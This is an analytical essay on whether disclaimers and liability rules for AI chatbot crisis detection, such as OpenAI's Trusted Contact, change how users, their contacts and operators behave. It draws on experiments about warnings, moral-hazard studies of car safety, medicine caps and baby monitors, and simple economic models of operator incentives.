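The other two experiments used the warning that OpenAI has displayed in ChatGPT: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 medical students three cases, each written so that either of two diagnoses was plausible. Once a student had chosen one, the researchers presented an argument for the other and attributed it to ChatGPT. Students switched in 15.9% of cases when they saw the warning prominently displayed and in 15.3% when they didn't.

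The title overstates the result. The students gave ChatGPT's advice about half the weight that people typically give an adviser in such experiments, so a warning had little reliance to reduce. The estimate is also so imprecise that the warning could have halved or doubled the odds of a switch. Both diagnoses were defensible, so switching wasn't a mistake. Among students who kept their original diagnosis, 60% of those with the warning explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51% of those without it. The difference could be chance, but the warning may have made some of them think harder.

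*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) tested the same warning sentence on people without that wariness. In the first experiment, 603 US adults read an article. Most read a one-sided case for cutting taxes on the rich, written with ChatGPT, and one group of them saw the warning afterwards. This group agreed with the article's claims as much as those who had seen no warning, and their trust in AI-generated information was not significantly lower.

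Another group first read a 174-word explanation of why AI produces biased and false statements. They trusted AI less afterwards, but the article influenced them just as much. A second experiment, with 620 people and a longer explanation, had a similar result. A correction given after the article did reduce its influence. The correction told people that fact-checkers had found some of the article's arguments misleading, and outlined the main criticisms. The researchers could no longer detect any influence only when people received both the explanation and the correction.

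People can therefore become more sceptical of AI in general and still accept what it has just told them. If this holds for crisis detection, telling a contact about the limits of AI would do less than telling them what the absence of an alert means in a particular case. An operator can seldom tell them that, because it doesn't know when detection has missed a crisis. It could at least tell a contact when detection isn't running, for example because the person has moved to a shared workplace account that Trusted Contact doesn't cover.

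Blanchard and colleagues also report better results for warnings that describe where a system tends to fail. In a study by Cabrera and colleagues, such descriptions helped people catch errors in three kinds of task. A comparable notice about crisis detection might warn that the software misses hints spread over several evenings more often than it misses a plain statement. This could help a parent, but it might also show a user who wants to avoid an alert how to do so.

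#### Medical advice and weaker studies

Two further studies are less informative. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people 15 invented exchanges in which a chatbot gave medical advice, seven of them with a disclaimer. For those seven, between 50.4% and 88.7% of people would seek a second opinion. The lowest share was for sound advice about a rash, and the highest was for a chatbot that called heartburn "never dangerous". The content probably mattered more than the disclaimer, since most people recognized that the heartburn answer was wrong, and about 88% also wanted a second opinion on bad advice about a rash, even though it had no disclaimer.

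Denecke and Gabarron present their study as exploratory, and it can't show what effect the disclaimers had. They didn't vary the disclaimer separately from the rest of the answer, and its wording changed from one exchange to the next. Some of the published percentages for answers without a disclaimer are also inconsistent with each other.

Participants generally rated the chatbot as confident even when it hedged. One tentatively worded answer scored 5.71 out of 7 for confidence, close to the highest score for a firmly worded answer, 5.84. If people overlook hedges in an answer about their own health, they may well overlook the word "may" when an operator says it "may notify your trusted contact".

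Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, collected 378 ratings from 52 people, who read short passages about finance, medicine or AI. The disclaimer appeared in small type at the end, in bold at the end, in a banner at the top, or not at all. Its placement had no significant effect on how much people said it had influenced them. They rated its influence at 3.40 out of 5 when it was in bold and 3.12 when there was no disclaimer, so these ratings are not a good guide to what disclaimers do.

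One respondent said a disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits and therefore more trustworthy. Disclaimers could plausibly backfire this way. The people Varadarajan and colleagues surveyed highly valued honesty about limitations, so an operator that admits its detector is imperfect might increase trust in the detector. A single comment in a small study doesn't show how often that happens.

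### Reminders that the chatbot isn't human

Some US states, including New York and California, want companies to remind users regularly that a chatbot isn't a person. The public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo objected to these reminders in a February 2026 opinion article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, they argue that the reminders rest on a mistaken idea of why people become attached to chatbots. Users already know they are talking to software, and many confide in it because software won't judge them or gossip. A reminder might encourage them to confide more and so become more attached.

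Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also fear that reminders could hurt people who are already isolated. Someone whose only comfort is a chatbot may feel lonelier when reminded that it isn't human. In the most extreme case, they suggest, a reminder that the chatbot doesn't exist in this world could strengthen a suicidal person's wish to leave it.

The first half of this argument has more support than the second. In *Should chatbots remind you that they're not real?* (Kokal, 2026), Laestadius described earlier research in which Replika users formed long friendships and romances with a companion they knew was artificial. Some felt suicidal when it behaved erratically. This shows that a sudden change in a companion can be dangerous, but a brief notice from the operator is a much milder interruption. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo themselves call for more research into when reminders help and when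 operators should pause them.

A panel of the American Psychological Association, however, has encouraged developers to build in such notifications. Laestadius herself wants a ban on chatbots that lie about what they are, so the dispute is about repeated reminders during a conversation, not whether chatbots should be honest.

The one relevant experiment is inconclusive. In *Beyond the Assigned Label*, Ebrahimi, Weisker and colleagues (2026) randomly varied whether the mental health chatbot 187 people used was labeled as AI. The label made no significant difference to how empathetic people found the chatbot or how much they felt the session had helped. But each person had only one session, the participants weren't patients, and the researchers didn't check whether people believed the label. They caution against reading the result as proof that labels have no effect.

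Laestadius told Kokal that a realistic study would have to involve people in emotional crisis. Such a crisis is hard to imitate in a laboratory, and the study would be hard to get past an ethics board. The companies hold data that could be used to find out whether disclaimers change what people do. She would like them to share it with researchers and commit in advance to publishing whatever the researchers find.

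A reminder that Claude is an AI can't replace a disclaimer of crisis detection, nor can the disclaimer replace the reminder. A user who knows that Claude is software may expect it to notice danger because software never gets tired or distracted, and the reminder doesn't correct that expectation.

To an isolated user in despair, "we may not notice if you are in danger" could sound like abandonment, although someone who fears being reported might find it a relief. Telling a trusted contact or parent the same thing doesn't carry that risk, and they might otherwise become less watchful because no alert has come. An operator that hesitates to show users a blunt disclaimer therefore has less reason to withhold it from contacts or parents.

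### The experiment nobody has run

Researchers have tested the effects of contract terms, the disclaimer on dietary supplements, warnings to check an AI's answer, and labels that identify a chatbot as AI. In the experiments on AI errors, people had an answer they could question. When crisis detection misses a crisis, there is no alert to question, so even a warning that makes people check what they see might not prompt a relative to wonder whether there should have been one.

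None of the studies described here tested the disclaimer "do not rely on this to detect a crisis" or a similar one, and the table compiled by Blanchard and colleagues includes no such test. Skitka's flight simulation came closest, but every student with the aid got the same warning that it could miss things, so the study could not isolate the warning's effect.

A direct test could divide people who have just agreed to be a trusted contact into three groups. The first would see OpenAI's present guidance. The second would see a plainer message saying that the person could be in danger even if no alert is sent, and that the contact should keep in touch as usual. The third would see the plainer message and also learn how often the system misses a crisis, if OpenAI were willing to disclose it. Over the following year, the researchers would compare how often contacts in each group got in touch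 when they hadn't received an alert. They would also need to compare how quickly contacts responded to real alerts, because a message that made people doubt the system could delay help for someone whose crisis had been detected.

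## Do users take less care when a safety feature is present?

People often take somewhat less care when a safety feature is present, but in most of the better-studied cases the feature still seems to have prevented more harm than the reduced care caused. The evidence comes from cars, medicine bottles and baby monitors, because nobody has measured how crisis detection affects the care that users and their families take. The balance could be worse for crisis detection, because nothing published shows that it is nearly as dependable as an airbag, which almost always inflates when it should.

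### Taking less care on purpose or by mistake

Moral hazard means taking less care because one expects someone or something else to bear or prevent the harm. The term comes from insurance, where a driver with full cover may park on a riskier street because the insurer will pay for a theft. Risk compensation is similar. People take more risk because they feel better protected, as when a cyclist rides faster in a helmet, but they would still suffer the injury themselves. A brother who phones his sister less often because he is her trusted contact falls between the two. He expects the system to prevent the harm, but she is the one in danger if it fails.

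*An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* (Winston, Maheshri and Mannering, 2006) describes drivers who want to be safe but also want to arrive sooner. An airbag makes any given speed less dangerous, so a driver can use it to be safer, to go faster, or to do some of both, and none of these choices has to be a mistake. A well-informed driver could even choose to end up less safe than before if the time saved was worth it to him. Theory alone therefore can't predict whether a safety device will reduce injuries.

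A driver who overestimates the airbag accepts more danger than he meant to. Better information would slow him down, but it would not slow a driver who had judged the airbag correctly. Similarly, a disclaimer can at best correct a false belief about how much protection there is.

The brother in the earlier example could sensibly worry less after a month of silence if the detector catches 90% of crises, but that would be mostly a mistake if it catches only 40%. He would behave the same way in both cases, so a researcher couldn't judge his reliance from the number of phone calls he makes. The researcher would also need to know how often the detector works and how often the brother thinks it does.

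### Seat belts and airbags

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required carmakers to install safety features such as seat belts for all occupants, energy-absorbing steering columns and dual brakes. The economist Sam Peltzman tried to estimate how many people would have died without these rules. *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (Peltzman, 1975) argued that the evidence was broadly consistent with drivers taking more risks after the rules came in. According to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, he found that the rules had not reduced deaths at all, and concluded that more deaths among people outside the cars, such as pedestrians, had cancelled the benefit to occupants. Years later, in *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he recalled that his research assistant had looked for a benefit and couldn't find one.

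Other researchers soon disputed the result. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) cited several studies in which seat belts and safer car designs had substantially reduced occupant deaths. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) did find some offsetting, meaning that less careful driving cancelled part of the benefit, but the devices' direct effect was so much larger that it appeared to "swamp" the change in behaviour. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's basic model with richer data and found little or no offsetting.

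All this work used totals for whole populations. If careful drivers are the first to buy cars with a new safety device, those cars will have fewer crashes even if the device does nothing. To try to avoid this problem, Winston and colleagues followed 1,307 individual drivers in Washington State from 1992 to 1996, when airbags and antilock brakes were spreading. Of these, 271 switched to a car with an airbag and 270 to one with antilock brakes. Safety-conscious drivers were more likely to have both devices. Neither device had a statistically significant effect on collisions or injuries, and Winston and colleagues concluded that drivers had exchanged the extra safety for faster trips.

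Their data don't support such a firm conclusion. The sample included only 16 accidents with an evident injury or worse, too few for a non-significant result to be much evidence about how drivers behave. The best estimate was that airbags reduced the chance of such an accident by about 20%, but with a standard error of 25 percentage points, so anything from a 70% reduction to a 30% increase would fit reasonably well. Winston and colleagues infer "considerable" offsetting in a footnote because government engineers had predicted a reduction of up to 40%. But elsewhere in the paper they give the engineers' prediction as 20% for injuries and up to 40% for deaths. Against the 20% figure, their best estimate implies no offsetting. They also concede in the footnote that they can't rule out partial or complete offsetting.

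The point about who buys safety devices also applies to crisis detection. Adults have to choose to set up Trusted Contact, and those who do may already be more open with friends than those who don't. So if OpenAI reported that enrolled users came to less harm, that wouldn't show that the alerts had helped. Frequent phone calls from their contacts also wouldn't show that nobody had become less careful.

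### Child-resistant caps

In 1972, US regulators began to require child-resistant caps on aspirin and some other medicines. In *The Lulling Effect* (1984), the economist W. Kip Viscusi found that the caps had no significant effect on the rate of aspirin poisoning. Poisonings from painkillers as a group rose from 1.1 per 1,000 children under five in 1971 to 1.5 in 1980. Viscusi attributed 47% of that rise to an upward shift beginning in 1972 that growing sales couldn't explain. He estimated that the regulation had led to about 3,500 extra poisonings a year. The blog post *Regulations, even well-intentioned, may be dangerous* quotes his conclusion at length but wrongly calls these poisonings deaths, when most poisoned children survive.

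Parents may leave a safety cap off because it is a nuisance to open, or they may keep the bottle within reach because they think it is childproof. A parent who stops locking the medicine cabinet because the aspirin has a safety cap also exposes the child to bottles without one. Viscusi thought fully rational parents were unlikely to have produced so large an effect, and that the caps had more likely "lulled" parents into carelessness. He saw a similar pattern for prescription drugs and for cleaning and polishing products. *Consumer Behavior and the Safety Effects of Product Safety Regulation* extends the argument to technological safety rules in general, whose benefits may be "muted" by reduced precautions and by mistaken beliefs about how much protection the rules give.

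But Viscusi inferred the carelessness from poisoning rates and did not observe parents. An unexplained rise after 1972 could have other causes, such as parents reporting more incidents as poison centres became better known. The evidence on deaths is also much more favourable to the caps. Gregory Rodgers, an economist at the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, estimated in 1996 that they had cut young children's deaths from swallowing prescription drugs by about 45%. Agarwal, Lovegrove and colleagues call the packaging "a notable public health success" in *Circumstances Involved in Unsupervised Solid Dose Medication Exposures Among Young Children*. Viscusi and Rodgers could both be right. The caps are meant to delay children rather than stop them completely, and a child who is slowed down may swallow fewer pills, so deaths could fall while the number of incidents stayed the same.

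Agarwal and colleagues also collected evidence on why caps fail. In 2017, staff at five US poison centres asked 4,496 callers how a young child had got hold of pills. In 51.5% of cases involving prescription medicines, someone had taken the pills out of their original packaging, compared with 20.8% for over-the-counter products. When parents had moved their own pills to another container, the most common reasons were to remember to take them (36.5%) and to make travelling easier (34.3%). Loose pills had often been dropped or left out by accident.

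Few of these people seem to have been lulled. Someone who puts pills in a weekly organizer has given up the cap's protection for convenience, perhaps without thinking about children. The callers weren't asked whether safety caps had made them less careful about where they kept medicines, so the survey can't rule out the effect Viscusi described. It does show that a researcher looking only at poisoning rates could easily mistake ordinary forgetfulness for misplaced trust. Crisis detection presents the same difficulty, because a user who doesn't call a helpline may be relying on the chatbot to get help or may not want to talk to a stranger.

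The spillover to unprotected bottles also has a plausible counterpart. A brother who has come to rely on Trusted Contact may not know when his sister moves to an account or app that alerts nobody. He would then have dropped his backup in favor of a system that no longer covers her.

### Driver assistance

Carmakers tell drivers to keep watching the road when they use driver assistance, and researchers have asked drivers whether they do. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a US research charity, sponsored one of the fuller surveys, *Vehicle Owners' Experiences with and Reactions to Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (McDonald, Carney and McGehee, 2018). It covered 1,212 owners of recent cars, 509 of whom answered questions about blind-spot monitors, which usually show a light or make a sound when another vehicle is beside the car and hard to see in the mirrors.

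McDonald and colleagues asked how often owners relied on the monitor alone, without checking for themselves. Thirty percent did so at least sometimes, 25% rarely and 45% never. Only 21% knew that the monitor isn't designed to detect vehicles passing at extremely high speed. Another 28% wrongly thought it was designed to detect motorcycles, bicycles and pedestrians accurately, and 30% weren't sure. Yet 89% said they could explain how the system worked. Many drivers who skip the check are therefore probably making an error rather than an informed choice, although the researchers did not report whether these were the same drivers who misunderstood the monitor.

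A blind-spot monitor is a close parallel to Trusted Contact, because the driver treats an unlit warning light as a sign that the lane is clear. Owners seemed more cautious about features that act only in an emergency. When McDonald and colleagues asked about forward collision warning, 76% said the feature never made them feel comfortable looking away from the road, phoning or texting, and 75% said the same of automatic emergency braking. These questions described more obviously dangerous behaviour than skipping a glance over the shoulder, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that people are readier to drop a small, repeated check than to abandon caution altogether. In its fact sheet on the survey, the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2018) reported that 25% of owners with an alert for traffic crossing behind the car at least sometimes reversed without looking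 over their shoulder. Routinely asking a sister how she is doing is a similar small check.

The survey did not measure how often these drivers checked their blind spots before they had the monitor, and some may never have checked. Skipping the check also doesn't mean that the monitor made driving more dangerous overall. McDonald and colleagues cite research by Cicchino in which cars with blind-spot monitors, collision warnings and similar systems had fewer of the crashes that the systems are meant to prevent. The technology seems to have helped even though some drivers evidently relied on it too much.

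#### Cars that steer themselves some of the time

Partial automation controls both speed and steering on some roads, but the driver has to stay ready to take over. In *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022), the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) reported a survey of about 600 regular users of three such systems. No system on the market at the time could replace the driver, but 53% of Cadillac Super Cruise users, 42% of Tesla Autopilot users and 12% of Nissan ProPILOT Assist users were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving.

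Warnings can't easily explain the gap between 53% and 12%, since all three companies told drivers to pay attention. IIHS thinks design and marketing probably contributed. Super Cruise allows drivers to take their hands off the wheel for long periods, and its television advertisements showed them clapping along to a song. The name "Autopilot" suggests more ability than the car has, while "ProPILOT Assist" suggests that the system helps the driver. The owners also differed in age and sex and had chosen their own cars, so the survey can't show how much of the gap was due to the product. *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* (Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, 2024), the journal version of the survey, gives the group sizes as 200, 202 and 202. In all three groups, drivers said they were more likely to do other things while using the system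 than while driving unassisted.

US regulators found the same problem in crash records. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration closed an investigation of Autopilot in April 2024 after reviewing 956 reported crashes. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. The agency linked foreseeable misuse to at least 13 fatal crashes, and described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. It thought Tesla's methods of keeping drivers attentive were too weak for a system that let drivers do so little. Tesla had already recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen the warnings, and the agency opened a new inquiry into whether the recall was enough. In 2025 a Florida jury held Tesla partly responsible for a fatal crash in which the driver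 was using Autopilot.

Crash records show that overreliance on Autopilot can kill. Because they cover only crashes, they can't show how many drivers became less attentive, or whether the same people would have crashed more or less often without the system.

Experience seems to make the problem worse, as the laboratory work on steady automation would predict. In *Trust but Verify*, Carey describes AAA Foundation research in which drivers tended to pay less attention after some weeks of using assistance systems. But the drivers also used the systems more when highway driving was less demanding, which is a sensible way to relax. The same people can evidently respond rationally to a system in some ways and trust it too much in others.

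The newest survey suggests that part of the error comes from how people learn about these systems. In *Perceptions of and Experiences with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Mason, Reyes and colleagues (2026) questioned 3,466 drivers, recruited online, about adaptive cruise control and lane centering. Fewer than one in six buyers said the seller had told them what the systems needed to operate or when they might not work as expected. Most buyers who tried to learn about their cruise control did so by driving with it or consulting the manual. Buyers of new cars thought they understood the systems better than buyers of used cars did, but both groups showed a similar, incomplete understanding when tested.

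People who had rented or borrowed a car were seldom told anything about its systems. A trusted contact is in a comparable position, because somebody else chose the arrangement. But a borrower can learn how the car behaves by driving it, while the contact has no way to practise and may go for years without seeing the system work or fail.

### The Owlet infant monitor

The Owlet sock is the closest consumer product to an alert about another person. A parent puts it on a baby's foot, where a sensor measures heart rate and blood oxygen, and an alarm goes off if the readings leave a set range. Many parents buy such monitors because they fear sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS), the unexplained death of an apparently healthy baby, usually during sleep. But Owlet told buyers that its original Smart Sock wasn't a medical device and wasn't meant to prevent SIDS.

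Paediatricians have worried for years about moral hazard from home baby monitors. In its 2022 guidance on safe sleep, the American Academy of Pediatrics advised against using them to reduce the risk of SIDS, because there was no evidence that they do. It was also concerned that consumer monitors could make parents complacent and less likely to take recommended precautions that do have good evidence behind them, such as putting babies to sleep on their backs on a firm, flat surface without soft bedding.

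In October 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned Owlet that it was selling the Smart Sock without authorization. The FDA considered the sock a medical device because it was meant to identify low oxygen and a slow heart rate and sound an alarm. The agency acted because of the product's regulatory status, not because of complacency. Owlet stopped selling the Smart Sock in the US and in early 2022 released the Dream Sock, which lacked those alarms. In 2023 the FDA cleared a prescription monitor called BabySat and then authorized the Dream Sock to give health notifications for healthy babies aged 1 to 18 months. Authorization means the FDA was satisfied with the evidence for the device's stated purpose, which doesn't include preventing SIDS.

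In 2018, Bonafide and colleagues tested the earlier model, the Owlet Smart Sock 2, and another consumer monitor, Baby Vida, on babies in hospital. The Owlet detected low oxygen but performed inconsistently, and Baby Vida never detected it. A parent at home could not have told the two apart by the absence of alarms, because most babies' oxygen is normal on most nights.

There is much less evidence about what parents do. *Initial Experience and Usage Patterns With the Owlet Smart Sock Monitor in 47,495 Newborns* (Dangerfield et al., 2017) analysed data from Owlet's own customers. More than nine in ten of the parents who answered a survey said they felt less anxious and slept better. That is a benefit, especially for exhausted parents, but it doesn't show whether they took less care, because a calmer parent may still follow every rule about safe sleep or may feel able to ignore one. To find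 out, researchers would have to record how babies were put to sleep before and after their parents got a monitor, and compare them with babies whose parents had none.

The Academy's warning is therefore a reasonable precaution rather than an established finding. Trusted Contact raises the same concern, and the evidence has the same gap. Contacts might well be glad of the reassurance, but a survey confirming this would not show how often they still phoned.

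### How many people could drop a backup before detection did harm?

Crisis detection can do good overall even if some people stop using a backup because of it. A simple model with illustrative numbers shows how many would have to do so before detection did more harm than good.

Suppose everyone who has a crisis starts with a backup, such as a friend they would tell, and the backup averts harm in a share *e* of crises. Without detection, harm occurs in the remaining 1 − *e*. An operator adds a system that catches a share *d* of crises, and every crisis it catches ends safely. The system and the backup succeed or fail independently. A share *s* of people drop the backup because they expect the system to work.

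Those who keep the backup come to harm only if both protections fail, which happens in (1 − *d*)(1 − *e*) of their crises. Those who drop it come to harm whenever the system misses, in 1 − *d* of theirs. Over everyone, the share harmed is:

harm with detection = (1 − s)(1 − d)(1 − e) + s(1 − d) = (1 − d)(1 − e + se)

Detection reduces total harm if this is less than 1 − *e*. Multiplying out and cancelling leaves se(1 − d) < d(1 − e), and therefore:

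s < d(1 − e) ÷ [e(1 − d)]

If 1,000 crises occur and a backup averts harm in half of them, 500 people come to harm without detection. If a detection system catches 40% of the crises, that number falls to 300 when nobody drops the backup and rises to 600 when everybody does. The benefit disappears when 67% drop it. If the system catches only 18%, 410 people come to harm when nobody drops the backup and 820 when everybody does, and the benefit disappears when 22% drop it. The 18% comes from the banner test of ChatGPT Health, which counted banners rather than averted crises, so it isn't an estimate of *d* for any product.

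| Share of crises the system catches | Backup averts 20% | Backup averts 50% | Backup averts 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 88% | 22% | 5% |
| 40% | No limit | 67% | 17% |
| 90% | No limit | No limit | No limit |

The table gives the share of people who could drop the backup before detection increased total harm. When the system is better than the backup, everyone could drop it, because even someone who replaces the backup with the system is safer. The danger is greatest for people with good backups and poor detection. If friends and family become less attentive, a woman whose brother phones every evening and listens well has much more to lose than someone whose friends seldom call.

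Two of the assumptions make detection look more effective than it is. A crisis that the system catches may still end badly, since the contact may be asleep or the user may ignore a helpline number. If only half the crises caught by the 40% system end safely, *d* is effectively 20% and the limit falls from 67% to 25%. The system and the backup may also fail in the same cases, such as when someone hides their despair from everyone, including the chatbot. If both fail in 40% of crises, instead of the 30% that independence implies, the limit falls from 67% to 50%.

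The opposite could also be true, because many people tell a chatbot things they wouldn't tell a friend. If detection works mostly where friends would have noticed nothing, both might fail in only 20% of crises, and the limit would rise to 75%. Nobody knows which pattern is more common.

No one has measured the share *s* for crisis detection either. The 30% of owners who at least sometimes relied on a blind-spot monitor alone can't substitute for it, because skipping a glance on some journeys isn't the same as no longer relying on a friend. The share could also differ between users and contacts. The model can count two contacts who each phone half as often as roughly one who stopped phoning altogether.

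### People who have no backup to drop

The best reason to expect imperfect detection to help is that many people in crisis have nobody to tell, or would tell nobody. They have no other support to give up, so they can't become less safe that way. For them, a system that catches 18% of crises is better than nothing, and an operator that withheld it for fear of moral hazard would protect other people but leave these people worse off.

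If only a share *b* of people have a backup, replacing *e* with *be* in the formula gives the share of those people who could drop it before total harm rose. If half of people have a backup that works half the time, the limit for the 18% system rises from 22% to 66%. For the 40% system, total harm would not rise even if everyone with a backup dropped it.

The share *b* is probably well below 1, since 40% of the people Varadarajan and colleagues surveyed had no one they trusted to talk to. Some people who confide in software at three in the morning probably also have no friend they could call at that hour.

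This argument is much stronger for helpline banners than for Trusted Contact. A banner can reach someone who is completely alone, but Trusted Contact's alerts don't help people who have no one to name. Everyone enrolled in it has at least one person who has agreed to help, and that person may become less watchful because of the alerts.

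## Do disclaimers weaken an operator's reason to improve detection?

Disclaimers probably weaken an operator's reason to improve detection, because an operator that bears less of the cost of a missed crisis gains less from better detection. Nobody has measured the size of this effect. But operators have kept adding safeguards while disclaiming them, and some might never have offered crisis detection if they had expected to pay for every miss.

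### When each side can leave the care to the other

Both the operator and the people around the user can reduce the harm from a crisis. The operator can make its detector more sensitive, and a user's brother can keep phoning her whether or not he gets an alert. Economists call it two-sided, or double, moral hazard when each side can take less care and leave part of the harm to the other.

Cooper and Ross (1985), in *Product Warranties and Double Moral Hazard*, use this idea to explain why warranties cover only part of a buyer's loss. A washing machine may break because the maker used a weak part or because the owner overloaded it. A warranty that covers every breakdown gives the owner little reason to be gentle, but without any warranty the maker has less reason to build a sturdy machine. Cooper and Ross (1988), in *An Intertemporal Model of Warranties*, say the problem arises because buyers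 can't readily observe quality and sellers can't observe how carefully buyers use the product. Both conditions hold for crisis detection. Users don't know how often the software misses a crisis, and OpenAI doesn't know whether a trusted contact still phones the user. A broad disclaimer, like the lack of a warranty, gives the operator less reason to improve detection.

*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) describes the same problem in accident law. If injurers always pay for the whole loss, victims have no financial reason to be careful. In theory, a negligence rule can solve this. Injurers pay only if they took less care than the court requires, so they take that much care to avoid paying. Victims also take care because they expect to bear any loss that still occurs.

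The part about victims applies poorly to suicide. Damages can't make up for a death the way they can for a dented car, and hardly anyone in a crisis would neglect their own safety because the operator might have to pay their family. If users and contacts take less care, it is because they expect the detector to work. Making operators pay for misses would therefore do little to make users careless, unless people trusted the detector more because the operator was liable.

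Competition could in principle replace liability. In Shavell's analysis, firms take the right amount of care without liability if customers can see how risky each firm's product is, because customers will pay less for a dangerous one. If customers know only the average risk, a firm can't charge more for a safer product, so without liability it spends nothing on safety. Crisis detection is closer to the second case. An operator may attract parents by announcing alerts, but it can't attract them by cutting its miss rate from 60% to 10% if they never learn either figure.

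### A model of the operator's choice

A small model shows how a disclaimer could affect sensitivity. Let *d* be the share of crises the operator detects, and *h* the expected harm if it detects none, expressed in money. The operator bears a share *λ* of the harm that remains, and *C* measures how expensive detection is. The operator chooses *d* to minimise:

operator's cost = Cd²/2 + λh(1 − d)

The first term is spending on detection, which rises faster as *d* grows because the easy cases come first. The second is the operator's share of the harm from misses. A small increase in *d* costs *Cd* per unit and saves *λh*, so the operator stops improving the detector when the two are equal:

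d = λh ÷ C

Suppose *h* is 0.6 and *C* is 1 (both invented). An operator that bears all the harm chooses a sensitivity of 0.6. If a disclaimer cuts its share of the harm to 0.2, it chooses 0.12, and the harm from missed crises rises from 0.24 to 0.53.

Few operators would go from bearing everything to bearing a fifth, because liability is only one source of *λ*. Bad publicity drives users away, regulators can fine the operator, and its staff may care about users for their own sake. If liability contributes 0.3 to *λ* and the other sources contribute 0.3, a disclaimer that removes liability halves sensitivity from 0.36 to 0.18. If liability contributes only 0.05, the same disclaimer lowers sensitivity from 0.21 to 0.18.

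Even without a disclaimer, the law may well give operators little reason to improve detection. Shavell explains that courts traditionally hold a defendant liable only if it was more likely than not the cause of the loss, so a firm that expects the probability that it caused a loss to stay below 50% has no legal reason to reduce the risk. A family suing over a missed crisis might have to show that an alert would probably have saved the person, although the contact receiving it could have been asleep. *Liability for accidents* (Shavell, 2008), a later survey, adds that firms too poor to pay for the harm they cause have too little reason to prevent it. Liability insurance can also weaken the incentive if the insurer can't observe how careful the firm is.

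The sources of *λ* aren't independent, either. Outsiders seldom see misses, and lawsuits are one of the main ways they hear about them. If a disclaimer helps an operator get a case dismissed early, it may also spare the operator months of bad publicity.

A disclaimer could compensate for a weaker detector by persuading users and contacts to keep their backups, which would lower *h*. But in this example, *h* would have to fall from 0.6 to about 0.25 for harm to be as low as when the operator bears the full cost. Experiments on disclaimers give little reason to expect a change that large.

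### Why liability might make operators withdraw detection

In the model so far, an operator bears its share of the harm whether or not it offers detection. If liability falls only on operators that offer detection, an operator can avoid liability by not offering it. The rule of voluntary undertaking could have this effect, since someone who starts a protective service without being required to may owe a duty to perform it carefully.

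| What the operator does | Sensitivity | Harm from misses | Operator's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers detection and bears all the harm | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Offers detection and bears a fifth of the harm | 0.12 | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| Offers no detection and bears none of the harm | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |

An operator that bears all the harm loses 0.42 even at the sensitivity that minimizes its loss, while an operator that offers no detector loses nothing. The first operator will therefore withdraw its detector unless it gains more than 0.42 from having one, perhaps through good publicity or by reassuring parents. A disclaimer lowers that threshold to 0.11. An operator that values the detector at 0.2 would therefore offer it only with a disclaimer, and a disclaimed detector does less harm than none.

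An operator that values the feature at 0.5 would offer it with or without a disclaimer, so in that case the disclaimer more than doubles the harm. Whether disclaimers help overall depends on how many operators would otherwise withdraw the feature. With these numbers, and operators of equal size, disclaimers reduce total harm only if more than 80% would withdraw it without them. The exact share means little, but the example shows that keeping a weak detector in service may not be worth weakening all the good ones.

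Two opinion articles argue for less liability. In *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem*, published by the news site Transformer, Jess Miers and Ray Yeh argue that "increased liability discourages investment in improving suicide detection and mitigation". Miers is a computer scientist and an assistant professor at the University of Akron School of Law, where Yeh is a first-year student. If an operator could be sued over any conversation later linked to a death, they expect it to protect itself by showing the 988 number at every hint of distress or ending the conversation. Either response could shame people or stop them from confiding. Miers and Yeh suggest that lawmakers fund better detection and consider a liability shield.

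Their model is Section 230, the US law that protects online services from most liability for what users post. Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide* takes up their argument and explains the precedent. Before Section 230, a court ruling against the online service Prodigy had exposed services that moderated posts to more liability than services that did nothing, so the safest legal advice was not to moderate. Techdirt, a technology blog that has long defended Section 230, fears that software which flags risk and passes cases to trained people could likewise become "a liability sinkhole". The table shows almost the same situation, with the operator that tries to help paying more than the one that doesn't.

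Techdirt also doubts that courts can tell which conversation caused a death, since roughly half of those who die by suicide had recently told a doctor that they had no such intention. But if causation is that hard to prove, many plaintiffs will lose, and operators should fear damages less, though they would still have to pay for lawyers and endure the publicity.

Neither article names an operator that withdrew crisis detection, or decided not to build it, because of liability. Their main evidence is that social media companies have heavily restricted discussion of suicide under regulatory pressure. But a company has to find posts about suicide before it can remove them, so this precedent suggests that operators under pressure may detect many crises but respond to them badly, which is a serious problem but different from giving up detection.

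A Techdirt reader objected that stores would quickly stop selling a physical product that sometimes persuaded people to kill themselves, however useful others found it. The comparison is fair for a chatbot that encourages suicide, but weaker for a detector that misses a crisis the chatbot did nothing to cause, because the person would have been no safer without the detector.

### A minimum duty on every operator

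Operators gain nothing by withdrawing detection if the law requires a minimum level of detection from all of them. If every operator pays for the harm from crises it fails to detect, including operators that offer no detection, then offering nothing costs 0.6 in the model and offering detection costs 0.42. If the law instead requires a sensitivity of 0.6 and makes operators pay only when they fall short, an operator that complies spends 0.18 on detection and pays no damages.

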